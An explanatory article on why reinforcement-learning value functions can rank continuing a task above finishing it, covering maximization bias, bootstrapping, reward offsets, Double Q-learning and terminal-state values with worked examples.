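# Why Learned Value Functions Can Rank Continuing Above Finishing the Task

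## How a value function compares finishing with continuing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to events in a task. Many agents choose actions using a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation or action. The agent compares the estimates for its available actions and takes the action with the highest one. In a task that has an end, one action sometimes finishes the task while the others continue it. If the finishing action gets a lower estimate than another action, the agent continues when it should finish. For example, it circles near the exit of a maze, or shuffles pieces in a chess game that it could win on the next move.

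Two different faults can lead a value function to rank continuing above finishing. Its estimates may be wrong and make continuing look better than it is, or they may be accurate and the reward function really does give more reward for continuing. Better learning can correct wrong estimates, but it can't fix a reward function that favours delay, and may make the agent delay more reliably.

### States, rewards and values

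In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the agent's situation as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a state, a description of its circumstances that ideally includes everything relevant to what happens next. It picks an action, then receives a reward and a new state. An episode is one run through the task, such as a single game. It ends in a terminal state, after which a new episode starts afresh. For chess, Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including every move before the end. For a maze, they mention a common alternative of −1 for every step before escape, which encourages the agent to escape quickly.

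What the agent tries to maximise is the sum of the rewards still to come, which goes by the name of the return. Most methods discount it. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward loses one per cent of its value for each step the agent waits. Discounting keeps endless sums finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here. But discounting also changes the objective. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) treat the undiscounted total as the ideal and the discounted sum as the practical substitute. They find that raising γ can fail to close the gap between the behaviours that are best under each objective.

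The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward. The action-value function Q(s, a), or Q-function, is the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. Both depend on the policy the agent follows afterwards, which is the rule by which it chooses actions. Unless stated otherwise, the values below are for an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. An agent with good action values can simply take the action with the largest Q, which is called the greedy choice.

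Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, gives a numerical example of such a choice. A robot moves about a small grid with two exits, one worth +1 and one worth −1, and each move goes astray one time in five. In one square near the bad exit, moving left has an expected value of 0.6511, down 0.6323, up 0.5931 and right 0.4375. The robot goes left because the greedy rule picks the highest value regardless of the margin, which here is less than 0.02.

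### How an ending enters the learning target

An agent starts out ignorant of these numbers and has to learn them from experience. The best-known method is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. After each step the agent forms a target for the action it has just taken and moves its estimate some fraction of the way toward that target. The target has two forms:

- r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), if the episode goes on in the next state s′, where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there;
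- r alone, if the episode has ended.

The difference between these two lines matters most in the algorithm here. When an action ends the episode, its target is a reward the agent actually received, but when the episode continues, most of the target is usually another estimate, the agent's current value for its best next action. Updating an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. So the agent compares a finishing action, which it learns about directly, with continuing actions whose values rest partly on its own estimates.

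An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the training target depends on whether a step ends the episode. It uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which stores the Q-function in a neural network. The reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best next action has an estimated value of 5. If the episode continues, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the step ends the episode, the target is 1. If the network currently values the action at 4.2, the first target raises that estimate by some fraction of 1.75, and the second lowers it by some fraction of 3.2.

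Textbooks use different rules to ensure that nothing after the end of a task counts toward its value. Sutton and Barto set the value of every action in a terminal state to zero, while *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets the discount factor to zero there.

Designers have some control over where an episode ends, and they have used it deliberately. In Atari games that give the player several lives, the original DQN treated the loss of one life as the end of an episode during training, although the game went on. This removes all future reward from the target of any action that loses a life, so such actions come to rank below actions that keep the player alive. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) compared training with and without this rule in the game Breakout, and the average score rose much faster with it. The rule helps here because the agent should avoid losing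 a life, but ending an episode at success removes future reward in the same way, so finishing the task can rank below continuing.

### One step from completion

The smallest example that contains the whole problem has one state and two actions. The agent stands one action away from completing its task. If it finishes, it receives a reward R and the episode ends. If it waits, it receives a reward c and finds itself in the same state again. (The chess player with mate on the board is in roughly this position, with R = 1 and c = 0, provided that the mate is still there next move.)

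Finishing is worth R, since nothing follows. Waiting for one step and then finishing is worth c + γR: the agent collects c now and R one step late. Subtract, and the finishing margin, the value of finishing minus the value of the best continuing action, comes out as

R − (c + γR) = (1−γ)R − c.

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and c = 0, finishing is worth 0.01 more than continuing, or one per cent of the reward.

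This assumes that the agent finishes right after waiting once. It could wait longer. Waiting n times and then finishing is worth

c/(1−γ) + γⁿ · (R − c/(1−γ)),

where c/(1−γ) is the worth of waiting forever. As n grows, this value slides steadily from R toward c/(1−γ) and never turns back. So there is no clever middle course, no ideal number of waits. If c is below (1−γ)R, the agent does best to finish at once. If c is above it, the agent does best never to finish, and every further wait is an improvement by the standard of the stated reward. When the two are exactly equal, it makes no difference when the agent finishes, or whether it does.

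The table gives the values for R = 1 and γ = 0.99.

| Reward for waiting, c | Wait once, then finish | Wait forever | Best choice | Finishing margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.98 | −1 | finish | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | finish | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.5 | finish | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | no difference | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 2 | wait forever | −1 |

The last row gives the margin between finishing now and waiting forever, R − c/(1−γ) = −1, because an agent that gains by waiting once gains by waiting again, so its best continuation is never to finish. The simple formula would give −0.01, since it compares finishing now with finishing one step later. Both margins are negative, but the first is a hundred times larger in size. Without a penalty for waiting, finishing can lead by at most (1−γ)R, which is tiny when γ is near 1, while a small reward for waiting can put continuing far ahead.

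Real tasks rarely offer an action that leaves everything unchanged. A robot that steps away from the goal needs another step to come back. If it receives no reward on the way, its return is γ²R, and the margin grows only from about 0.01 to about 0.02.

### Why continuing can come out ahead

The example yields three cases, and they call for different repairs.

The first case is an agent with a suitable reward but a wrong value estimate. With c = 0, the true value of the state is 1, because the agent can finish at once. If the learned estimate has drifted up to 1.02, the target for waiting is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. Finishing brings only 1, so the greedy choice is to wait. An overestimate of just over 1% is enough to cause this. If the agent keeps waiting, it collects no reward, so nothing in the task supports the estimate.

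In an environment this simple, each wait shrinks the inflated estimate a little until the error is corrected. An agent that starts with an estimate of 2 for waiting, and moves it all the way to the target at every update, needs 69 waits before it ranks finishing higher. If it moves the estimate only a tenth of the way each time, it needs 693. Sutton and Barto report that, in general, Q-learning with a separate entry for every state and action converges to the correct values, given suitable step sizes, as long as the agent keeps updating every entry. An agent that stores its values in a neural network has no such guarantee, and new overestimates can build up faster than the old error shrinks.

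In the second case the value estimate is correct and the reward favours continuing. With c = 0.02, an agent that waits forever collects a return of 2, while an agent that finishes gets 1. The textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions* gives the classic illustration, on the same grid that Gao uses. In the standard version, each square other than the exits carries a reward of −0.04, and the best policy takes a cautious route to the +1 exit. If that reward is even slightly positive, the best policy avoids both exits forever. The chapter does not use discounting here, so the agent's total reward grows without limit and eventually exceeds the reward from either exit. Discounting weakens this effect but does not remove it, because waiting is still better when its reward per step exceeds (1−γ)R, where R is the completion reward. That threshold shrinks as the agent gives more weight to the distant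 future, from a hundredth of R at γ = 0.99 to a thousandth at γ = 0.999.

The remaining case is a near-tie. With c = 0, the correct values favour finishing by only 0.01, or by 0.001 if γ is 0.999, and by nothing without discounting. An agent with exact values would finish, but a learned value function is never exact, and errors that would be harmless elsewhere decide the choice here. This could be classed as a case of wrong estimates, but it is useful to treat it separately because reducing the error below 1% of R may be very hard, whereas a penalty of 0.01 for each step of waiting doubles the margin. A near-tie can also lead to a large loss. One wait loses only 0.01, but the agent then returns to the same state and, if its estimates have not changed, waits again, until the whole reward of 1 is gone.

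The greedy choice depends only on the order of the values, so adding 50 to the value of every action in a state would not change it. But adding the same amount to every reward can change the order, because the value after an ending stays fixed at zero. Suppose c = 0 again and we add 0.02 to the reward of every step, including the last. Finishing collects the addition once and is now worth 1.02. Waiting forever collects it at every step and is worth 2, so it now ranks above finishing.

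Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, argues that zero is a neutral value for what follows an ending only if rewards average out to zero. In his account, software libraries assume zero for lack of a better number. Where rewards are always positive, a successful ending is valued below ordinary states, and the agent goes on looking for something better. Sutton and Barto would presumably reply that zero is not an assumption in an episodic task, since by definition no reward follows the end. Both positions are tenable. Kobayashi has robots in mind, where an episode often stops for safety or to save time, and where the designer may never have meant the stop to carry a value.

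The ranking can also fail in the opposite direction and make the agent stop too soon. On the grid in *Making Complex Decisions*, when each step carries a penalty of 1.6284 or more, the best policy generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1. The value estimates are again correct for an unsuitable reward, but now the penalties on the way to a good exit outweigh the benefit of reaching it. Kobayashi describes the same effect in robot learning, where rewards that are always negative make the value of zero after an ending look attractive and can draw the agent back to endings that are failures. Wrong estimates can have the same result, because an agent that undervalues continuing will give up on a task it could have completed. A designer who lowers the value of continuing to stop an agent from dawdling can cause this mistake.

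## How bootstrapping inflates the value of continuing

When the estimated value of finishing is wrong, further examples of finishing pull it back toward R, the completion reward. Errors in the value of continuing can persist because the target for continuing includes the largest of the agent's own estimates for the next state. An error in those estimates enters the next target, and taking the largest favours errors that are too high.

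### Why the largest estimate is too high on average

Suppose the next state offers two actions, both with a true value of 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two averages 1.025, because it is 1.05 in three cases out of four and 0.95 only when both are low. This upward error is called maximization bias.

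Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out its size for m actions that have equal true values and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. Put each error on a scale from 0 (for −ε) to 1 (for ε). The chance that all m errors lie below a point u on this scale is uᵐ, and from this it follows that the largest lies at m/(m+1) on average. Back on the original scale, the largest error averages

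2ε · m/(m+1) − ε = ε(m−1)/(m+1).

The learning target discounts the value of the next state, so the bias in the target is γε(m−1)/(m+1). With four actions (m = 4), ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.03. When waiting earns nothing and R = 1, finishing is worth only 0.01 more than continuing, or about 0.02 more if continuing means stepping away and coming back. The bias is larger than either difference, even though no single estimate is off by more than 0.05.

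The bias is largest when the actions' true values are equal. Thrun and Schwartz show that it lies between zero and this figure, depending on how close the best actions are in value. They expect it to be near the maximum in fine-grained navigation, where most movements lead to places of about equal merit, and near zero in games, where few moves are good. The bias may be larger in a won chess position, where many different moves can keep the win.

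The largest estimate can be too high even when the errors aren't independent or evenly spread. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) proves a lower bound on this overestimate for errors from any source. If m actions have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). For four actions and a root-mean-square error of 0.03, the bound is about 0.017, again more than 0.01.

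Thrun and Schwartz also asked when this bias should make Q-learning fail. They considered a task that pays 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and assumed the full bias, b = ε(m−1)/(m+1), at every step of the best path. One step before the last, the learned value is γ(1+b), while finishing is worth 1. The earlier position therefore has a higher learned value than finishing when γ > 1/(1+b). Equivalently, γb > 1−γ, meaning that the discounted bias exceeds the lead that finishing has over a single wait. With b = 0.03, this happens when γ is above about 0.971. With four actions, avoiding it requires errors within about ±0.017 for γ = 0.99 and ±0.0017 for γ = 0.999.

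In their experiment, a simulated robot chose among five movement actions and received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. They tried six kinds of function approximator, which estimate values for many states at once instead of storing each in a table. Even with the one that worked best, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one of the neural networks, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in the task could be above 1. They measured performance as the share of starting positions from which the robot reached the goal, which doesn't distinguish a robot that stayed one step from the goal from one that wandered elsewhere.

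### How a loop sustains an error

Maximization bias explains how an overestimate arises, but whether it lasts depends on where the continuing action leads. A loop is the worst case because the agent updates its inflated estimate toward a target computed from that same estimate.

In the one-state example with R = 1 and no reward for waiting, each full update multiplies an inflated estimate for waiting by γ, so the time to correct it depends heavily on γ. An estimate of 1.5 falls below 1 after 41 updates at γ = 0.99 and after 406 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1, the target equals the current estimate, so an inflated estimate of any size never changes.

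This error is also hard to see in training. Learning algorithms reduce the gap between an estimate and its target, and that gap can be small even when the estimate is wrong. For an estimate that is half a unit too high, the gap is zero at γ = 1 and 0.015 at γ = 0.99.

So far the loop has received no new errors. Suppose instead that each update adds the bias b before discounting. The estimate then settles where q = γ(q + b), which gives

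q = γb/(1−γ).

With b = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, waiting settles at 2.97, almost three times the value of finishing. In its effect on the estimates, a bias of 0.03 works like a reward of about 0.03 for every wait, and any real reward above 0.01 would already have made endless waiting the best policy. The agent acts as if someone were paying it to wait, but it never receives the payment. (This is an upper figure. It assumes fresh errors at each update and several equally good actions all along the loop.)

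The clearest demonstration is the roulette experiment in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning*, which gave a Q-learning program 170 possible $1 bets and one action that walks away with $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average and returns the player to the same state, so walking away is the right choice. The discount factor was 0.95. After 100,000 rounds, each updating all 171 actions, the program valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. When the step size shrank more slowly over time, the figures were $9.58 to $9.64. The program stored its values in a table rather than a neural network, so the only noise came from the wheel.

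The roulette result shows that Q-learning with a table can converge too slowly for its eventual convergence to help much in practice. The slower of the two runs used a step size of 1/n at the nth update. Each update then removes only about 0.05/n of the inflation, so the inflation shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.05). Going from 1,000 rounds to 100,000 removes about a fifth of it, even if the wheel adds no further noise. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the overestimation in a small test problem with normally distributed rewards. Given the same 1/n step sizes, the bound holds for every exploration rule that tries the actions often enough.

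### When the agent stops trying to finish

A greedy agent that overvalues waiting will keep waiting, so it collects evidence about waiting but none about finishing. This does limited harm when the values are stored in a table, because the estimate for waiting still falls until it is below the estimate for finishing.

With a neural network, the estimated value of waiting may never fall below that of finishing, because the two estimates share most of their weights. An update meant to lower the value of waiting can lower the value of finishing too. If waiting starts at 1.5 and finishing at 1, and each wait lowers both by one per cent, waiting always ranks higher. Only a real example of finishing would raise the estimate for finishing back to 1, and the greedy agent produces none because it keeps choosing to wait.

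The usual safeguard is to make the agent act at random some of the time. With four actions and a random action one step in ten, the agent tries the finishing action about once in every 40 visits to the last state. But designers often reduce random action as training goes on. Van Hasselt and colleagues cut it to one step in a hundred in the tuned version of their Atari agent. In a game with 18 actions, that agent takes a given action by chance once in 1,800 steps. Their agents also learn from a memory of the latest million steps, so if an agent stops finishing, its examples of finishing eventually drop out.

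The same authors warn against confusing this overestimation with deliberate optimism, a technique in which designers set the values of untried actions high so that the agent will explore them. This optimism fades once the agent has tried an action, but the roulette program still overestimated its bets after trying each one 100,000 times.

### Actions that the data leave out

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of what other agents or people did and cannot try actions itself. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) describes how this inflates its value estimates. The learning target takes the maximum value over all actions available in the next state, including those that never occur there in the record. The network can only extrapolate values for these actions, and some will be far too high. The maximum selects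 those, and bootstrapping passes them on to earlier states. An agent with access to the task would try the overvalued action, get a worse result than predicted and correct the estimate. Without that correction, an offline agent keeps raising its values, in the worst case without limit.

Whether a learned value function ranks continuing above finishing can depend on which of the two is missing from the data. If the data come from experts who always finish as soon as they can, they contain no examples of waiting in the last state, so the learned value of waiting there is pure extrapolation. Expert demonstrations may therefore be poor data for learning that waiting is worse than finishing. Gulcehre and colleagues found results consistent with this in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation tasks. On data from a trained expert agent, simple imitation beat every offline method they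 tested. When they replaced a quarter of the expert's decisions with random ones, which filled gaps in the data, imitation got much worse, while the offline methods did as well as before or better. However, the experiment did not isolate the last step.

They propose leaving the maximum out of training. The target uses the value of the action that actually came next in the record, so the network learns how well the recorded behaviour did. The agent picks the highest-valued action only when it is put to use. They also add a penalty that pushes the values of actions missing from the record below the value of the recorded action. By itself, this penalty would favour frequent actions and lower the value of finishing in a record full of dawdling, so they give more weight to episodes that earned more reward. Across Atari data sets of various sizes, leaving out the maximum drastically reduced overestimation.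 That change alone scored about as well as ordinary Q-learning methods when data was plentiful, and considerably better when it was scarce.

### How value leaks between similar states

Function approximation can inflate the value of continuing even when the update doesn't take a maximum. A neural network tends to give similar values to states that look similar. This usually makes learning feasible, but near the end of a task, two states can look almost the same and differ greatly in value. For example, a robot at the exit is one step from success if it has the key, but may be a hundred steps away if it doesn't.

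*Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) studies this with an agent that moves at random through a plane divided by walls and receives a reward of 30 for entering certain small circles. The task is only to estimate the value of each position, with γ = 0.99, from 100 recorded walks of up to 2,000 steps. The paper compares two ways of learning these values. Monte Carlo regression fits each estimate to the whole return that the agent went on to collect. Temporal-difference learning bootstraps by fitting each estimate to the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next position. The true values come from simulating 1,000 walks from every point of a grid.

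One of their maps had two closed rooms with a reward only in the lower one, so every position in the upper room was worth exactly zero. Both methods wrongly assigned some value to the upper room. With Monte Carlo regression, the error stayed in a narrow band along the wall between the rooms. With bootstrapping, it spread across the upper room, because the estimates for positions near the wall served as targets for positions further in. The lower room's estimated value seemed to fall in exchange.

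They also prove that this must happen in a simple case. Imagine positions 0, 1, 2 and so on along a line. The agent steps away from 0 with probability p, which is below one half, and otherwise towards it. There are no rewards, so every position is worth zero, but the approximator is stuck with an error α at position 0. Temporal-difference learning then settles on an error of α·rˢ at position s, where

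r = (1 − √(1 − 4p(1−p)γ²)) / (2pγ).

As γ approaches 1, so does r, and the error hardly fades with distance. For p = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, r is about 0.956, and 64 per cent of the error remains ten positions away. With the same p and γ = 0.9, less than 5 per cent remains at that distance.

An agent that chose its own actions could easily get stuck on such values. If the exit is just behind a wall, positions on the wrong side of the wall take on some of the exit's value, and waiting there can rank above taking the long way round. The robot without the key could stay at the door for the same reason. These are extrapolations from a study of random walks, though the paper predicts that the problem will also occur more widely. Most of the leakage disappeared when the network was given coordinates that kept the two sides of each wall apart.

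A fully observed return contains no estimates, so an agent that circled for 1,000 steps without reward would record a return of zero for those steps. Thrun and Schwartz therefore recommend targets that include more of the observed rewards. Bootstrapping is still useful because whole returns are noisy and reflect whatever the agent did afterwards, including its mistakes. Learning from whole returns worked poorly in the offline Atari experiments of Gulcehre and colleagues.

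### Option pricing, where only the value of waiting is unknown

Finance has a problem with the same structure, in which the value of finishing doesn't have to be learned. An American put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price at any time up to an expiry date. The holder knows exactly what exercising it today would pay, which is the fixed price minus the market price, but has to estimate the value of keeping it.

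*Valuing American Options by Simulation* (Longstaff and Schwartz, 2001) estimates the value of holding an option by least squares. The method simulates many possible paths of the share price and works backwards from the expiry date. At each date it fits a curve that predicts the payoff from holding the option, given the current price. The simulated holder exercises if the immediate payoff is above the curve. The method uses the curve only for this decision, and carries back to the previous date the payoff that the path actually produced. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, who worked on the same problem at about the same time, instead carry back the larger of the immediate payoff and the fitted value, so their version fully bootstraps, with a maximum inside the target.

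Knowing the stopping payoff exactly reduces the upward bias of that maximum but doesn't remove it. Suppose exercising and holding are worth the same, and only the estimated value of holding has an error, uniformly distributed between -0.05 and 0.05. The larger of the two values is then too high by 0.0125 on average. If both values had independent errors of this kind, the average overestimate would be 0.0167.

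The expiry date helps more, because every chain of estimates ends there, after a known number of steps, with a payoff that does not have to be estimated. Overestimates can still add up as values are computed backward from expiry, but they cannot feed back into themselves as they do in the roulette example. A reinforcement-learning task with a fixed deadline has the same protection, as long as the agent's state includes the time left.

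Even so, option values come out too high. Woo, Liu and Choi (2018) identify one cause in the Longstaff–Schwartz method, which they call look-ahead bias. The method fits a curve to simulated paths, then uses it to decide when to exercise on those same paths, so each decision uses some information about the path's own future. They show that the bias grows in proportion to the number of terms in the curve divided by the number of paths, and that the method significantly overvalues multi-asset options. Their correction excludes each path from the fit used to decide when to exercise on that path.

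### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning applies the same principle to reinforcement learning. The agent keeps two sets of action values, Q₁ and Q₂, and assigns each new experience at random to one of them. To update Q₁, it looks up the action a* that Q₁ ranks highest in the next state and takes the value of that action from Q₂:

target for Q₁ = r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*).

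An action may have the highest value in Q₁ only because Q₁ overestimates it. Q₂ learned from different experiences, so on average it will not have the same error. If all the actions have the same true value, the bias disappears.

In the roulette experiment, Double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning and did not noticeably undervalue the bets. Van Hasselt also tested both on a small grid. Each step that didn't end the episode gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, averaging −1, and any action at the goal gave 5 and ended the episode. The best policy is to go straight to the goal and finish, which takes five actions. Over 10,000 experiments, Double Q-learning collected far more reward per step than Q-learning. Yet after 10,000 steps of learning, its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer to the true value than Q-learning's. Double Q-learning acted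 better because it ranked the actions correctly, even though its values for them were still wrong, and behaviour depends only on the ranking.

Two sets of values don't help with an error they share. If both assign waiting a value of 1.5 in the one-state loop, checking one against the other gives the same figure, so the correction takes as long as before.

Van Hasselt and colleagues applied the idea to DQN, which already has a second network, called the target network, that is copied from the main one every 10,000 steps. In their Double DQN, the main network chooses the next action and the target network estimates that action's value. They changed nothing else, so that comparing Double DQN with DQN would isolate the effect.

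They trained both algorithms on 49 Atari games with γ = 0.99, for 200 million frames per game. To measure overestimation, they compared the average estimated value during play with the discounted reward the trained agent actually collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose to extreme levels. The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester's performance.

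| Test on 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starts, median | 93.5 | 114.7 | – |
| Usual starts, mean | 241.1 | 330.3 | – |
| Starts from human play, median | 47.5 | 88.4 | 116.7 |
| Starts from human play, mean | 122.0 | 273.1 | 475.2 |

The gain was uneven. Road Runner rose from 233 to 617, while Centipede fell from 63 to 21. DQN played Pong perfectly despite slightly overestimating values. The paper's explanation for such cases is that if all values are too high by the same amount, the order of the actions stays the same, so the policy need not get worse.

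Overestimating every action's value by the same amount does not change how the actions rank, but an action that ends the episode does not get the same increase. Suppose the value of every state before the end is too high by d. The estimated value of each continuing action then rises by γd, so the order among them stays the same. The finishing action stays at R because no state follows it. At γ = 0.99, a d of just over 1% of R is enough to rank waiting above finishing. Such an agent would find its way to the goal without a mistake but not take the last step. The Atari scores can't confirm this argument, since most of these games reward continued play and few have a single action that completes the task.

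### What recent measurements show

Double DQN still overestimates action values because its target network is an older copy of the main network and shares many of its errors. Just after each copy, the two networks are identical. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained Double DQN five times on each of 57 Atari games and found that it overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) also lists remaining estimation error among the method's known limits.

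Nagarajan and colleagues trained two value functions, each taking its targets from the other, as in the original Double Q-learning. In their main version, the two functions share every network layer except the last. This version overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored better in 47. Its average score over the middle half of the results was 31 per cent higher.

Separating the two functions more reduced overestimation further. With entirely separate networks it fell so far that the agent often underestimated, and the advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23 per cent. In a test on 11 games, giving each separate network its own memory lowered the estimates again and substantially reduced the scores. The paper argues that overestimation can help or harm depending on the situation, and its results support this. But average overestimation across all the states of a game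 is too coarse a measure to show whether an agent will prefer to finish. The average could be close to zero while waiting in the last state is overvalued by 0.02, which is enough to rank waiting above finishing.

Double estimation reduces overestimation much less in offline training. Gulcehre and colleagues found that Double DQN severely overestimated values when trained on recorded Atari data, and that the overestimation was worse with less data. They conclude that the main source of error is extrapolation to unrecorded actions. Double DQN addresses the bias that comes from taking a maximum, but its two networks can both overvalue an action that is missing from their training data.

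### Corrections that make the agent stop too soon

Van Hasselt proves that the double estimator underestimates the maximum value when the actions differ in value but noise sometimes hides which one is best. Whenever Q₁ ranks the wrong action highest, the estimator uses Q₂'s value for that action, which is lower on average. Suppose an agent can stop now for 0.95, or go on to a state where one action brings 1 and the other 0.8. Going on is worth 0.99. If Q₁ ranks the wrong action highest one time in four, the double estimate for the next state averages 0.95, and going on appears to be worth 0.94. The agent therefore stops and gets 0.04 less than it could have. None of van Hasselt's experiments includes such a case, so how often it arises in practice is an open question.

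Actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their values, often use a stronger correction. Two widely used algorithms, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, train two critics and put the smaller estimate into the target. Nagarajan and colleagues stress that this method, clipped double Q-learning, differs substantially from the original double Q-learning. It is deliberately biased low. If the two critics' errors are independent and spread evenly over ±ε, the smaller estimate is too low by ε/3 on average.

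In a loop that is welcome. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 it works like a charge of 0.0165 for every wait, and finishing gains a comfortable lead. On a long road to the goal the agent pays the same charge at every step. Take a goal worth 1 that is 50 steps away, and let the smaller estimate enter the target each time. The true value at the start is 0.605. The learned value is

0.605 − 0.0165 × (1 − 0.605)/0.01 ≈ −0.05.

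An agent allowed to give up at any time for a reward of 0 would do so immediately. The example leaves out the upward bias from choosing the action with the highest estimated value. In a real system, that bias offsets some of the penalty.

Subtracting exactly the bias that the maximum adds would be better. Thrun and Schwartz suggested this in 1993 in the form of pseudo-costs, which penalize actions by the expected overestimate. This is difficult because, as van Hasselt points out, the bias depends on the number of actions and on the unknown distributions of rewards and transitions. The bias also changes from state to state. A penalty large enough to make an agent finish in an open room with many equivalent moves may make it turn back in a corridor with only one way forward.

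## The zero value after an ending and the level of all other values

If a value function overestimates every state before the ending by the same amount, it can keep an agent one step short of its goal. Adding a constant to every reward, called a reward offset, can have the same effect without any estimation error, because the value after the ending stays at zero.

### How an offset changes the finishing margin

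In the one-state example, the agent can finish for a reward R or wait for a reward c. Add k to the reward of every step. Finishing is now worth R + k. Waiting once and then finishing is worth c + k + γ(R + k), since the agent collects the offset on both steps. The finishing margin becomes

(R + k) − (c + k + γR + γk) = (1−γ)R − c − γk.

The k for the current step cancels because the agent gets it whichever action it takes. The remaining offset term, −γk, comes from one further step. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and c = 0, the margin is 0.01 − 0.99k, so any k above about 0.0101 ranks waiting above finishing. At γ = 0.999, the limit falls to about 0.001. Without discounting (γ = 1), R drops out of the margin, and with c = 0 any positive k has the same effect.

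The values are correct here, so better learning would not help. The designer may not notice having changed the task, since shifting rewards upward until none is negative looks like tidying. (Rewards learned from human behaviour can have an arbitrary level without anyone choosing it.)

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that adding a large enough constant to every reward makes it optimal to prolong the episode, while subtracting a large enough constant makes it optimal to end the episode as quickly as possible. The total an offset adds depends on how much of the episode is left, which differs between actions.

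### Paying the offset after the end

The offset changes the ranking only because it stops at the ending. Suppose instead that finishing leads to an absorbing state, where the agent receives k at every step forever. Finishing is then worth

R + k + γk/(1−γ) = R + k/(1−γ),

and waiting once before finishing is worth

c + k + γ(R + k/(1−γ)) = c + γR + k/(1−γ).

Both contain the same k/(1−γ), so the margin is again (1−γ)R − c, whatever the offset. Setting the value after the ending to k/(1−γ) instead of zero gives the same result without the agent having to go through those steps. De Asis and colleagues derive the same correction for a constant b subtracted from every reward, which gives −b/(1−γ). The table shows both versions for R = 1, c = 0 and γ = 0.99.

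| Offset k | Finish now, zero afterwards | Finish now, k forever afterwards | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.98 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 3 | 2 |

With the correction, finishing always beats endless waiting by 1. Without it, the lead shrinks as the offset grows and then turns negative.

By the same algebra, adding an offset k to every reward and keeping zero after the end produces the same ranking as keeping the original rewards and using −k/(1−γ) after the end. For k = 0.02 that value is −2, as if the agent lost 0.02 per step forever after completing the task. Zero is therefore the right value after an ending only at one particular level of reward. The level is natural in chess, where every move before the last brings 0, but a designer who gives a robot points for being close to a target may have picked the level for convenience.

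An offset k is harmless if episodes never end, because it shifts every return by the same k/(1−γ). It is also harmless if every episode lasts exactly T steps whatever the agent does, because every return then shifts by k(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ). To learn accurate values in the second case, however, the agent needs to know how much time is left in the episode.

### Experiments with shifted rewards

Kobayashi tested what the zero does in practice. His main simulations used two tasks, each in two physics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet. In Pendulum, the agent balances a pole, and the episode ends in failure if it cannot. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. He made versions of each task with only positive or only negative rewards, adding or subtracting 10 at every step where necessary. He trained two algorithms on each version for 2,000 episodes, one built on Soft Actor-Critic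 and the other on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another widely used actor-critic method. He repeated each combination with 12 random seeds and measured the median return over 100 test episodes.

He compared three ways of handling the end of an episode. The usual one sets the value after the ending to zero. Another ignores the ending and bootstraps from the last state as though the episode had gone on. His own method also starts from the estimate for the last state but lowers it.

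When the value after an ending was set to the usual zero, neither algorithm learned to balance the pendulum with negative rewards. The agents kept failing in the same way because failure stopped the negative rewards. Zero also gave poor results in Reacher when rewards were positive, and in the PyBullet version when they were negative. Ignoring the ending gave stable success in Reacher, but the PPO-based algorithm then failed at Pendulum with either sign of reward. The algorithm based on Soft Actor-Critic succeeded in all the versions when it ignored the ending. With deliberate underestimation, both algorithms solved every version.

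Kobayashi's method did less well on a second set of four tasks, which had sparse rewards or complicated dynamics. It scored poorly on one task with each algorithm, and he suspects too little exploration in one case and too much in the other. In the 2025 journal version, which used 24 tasks with different reward designs, the method raised the number of successes from 10 to 20.

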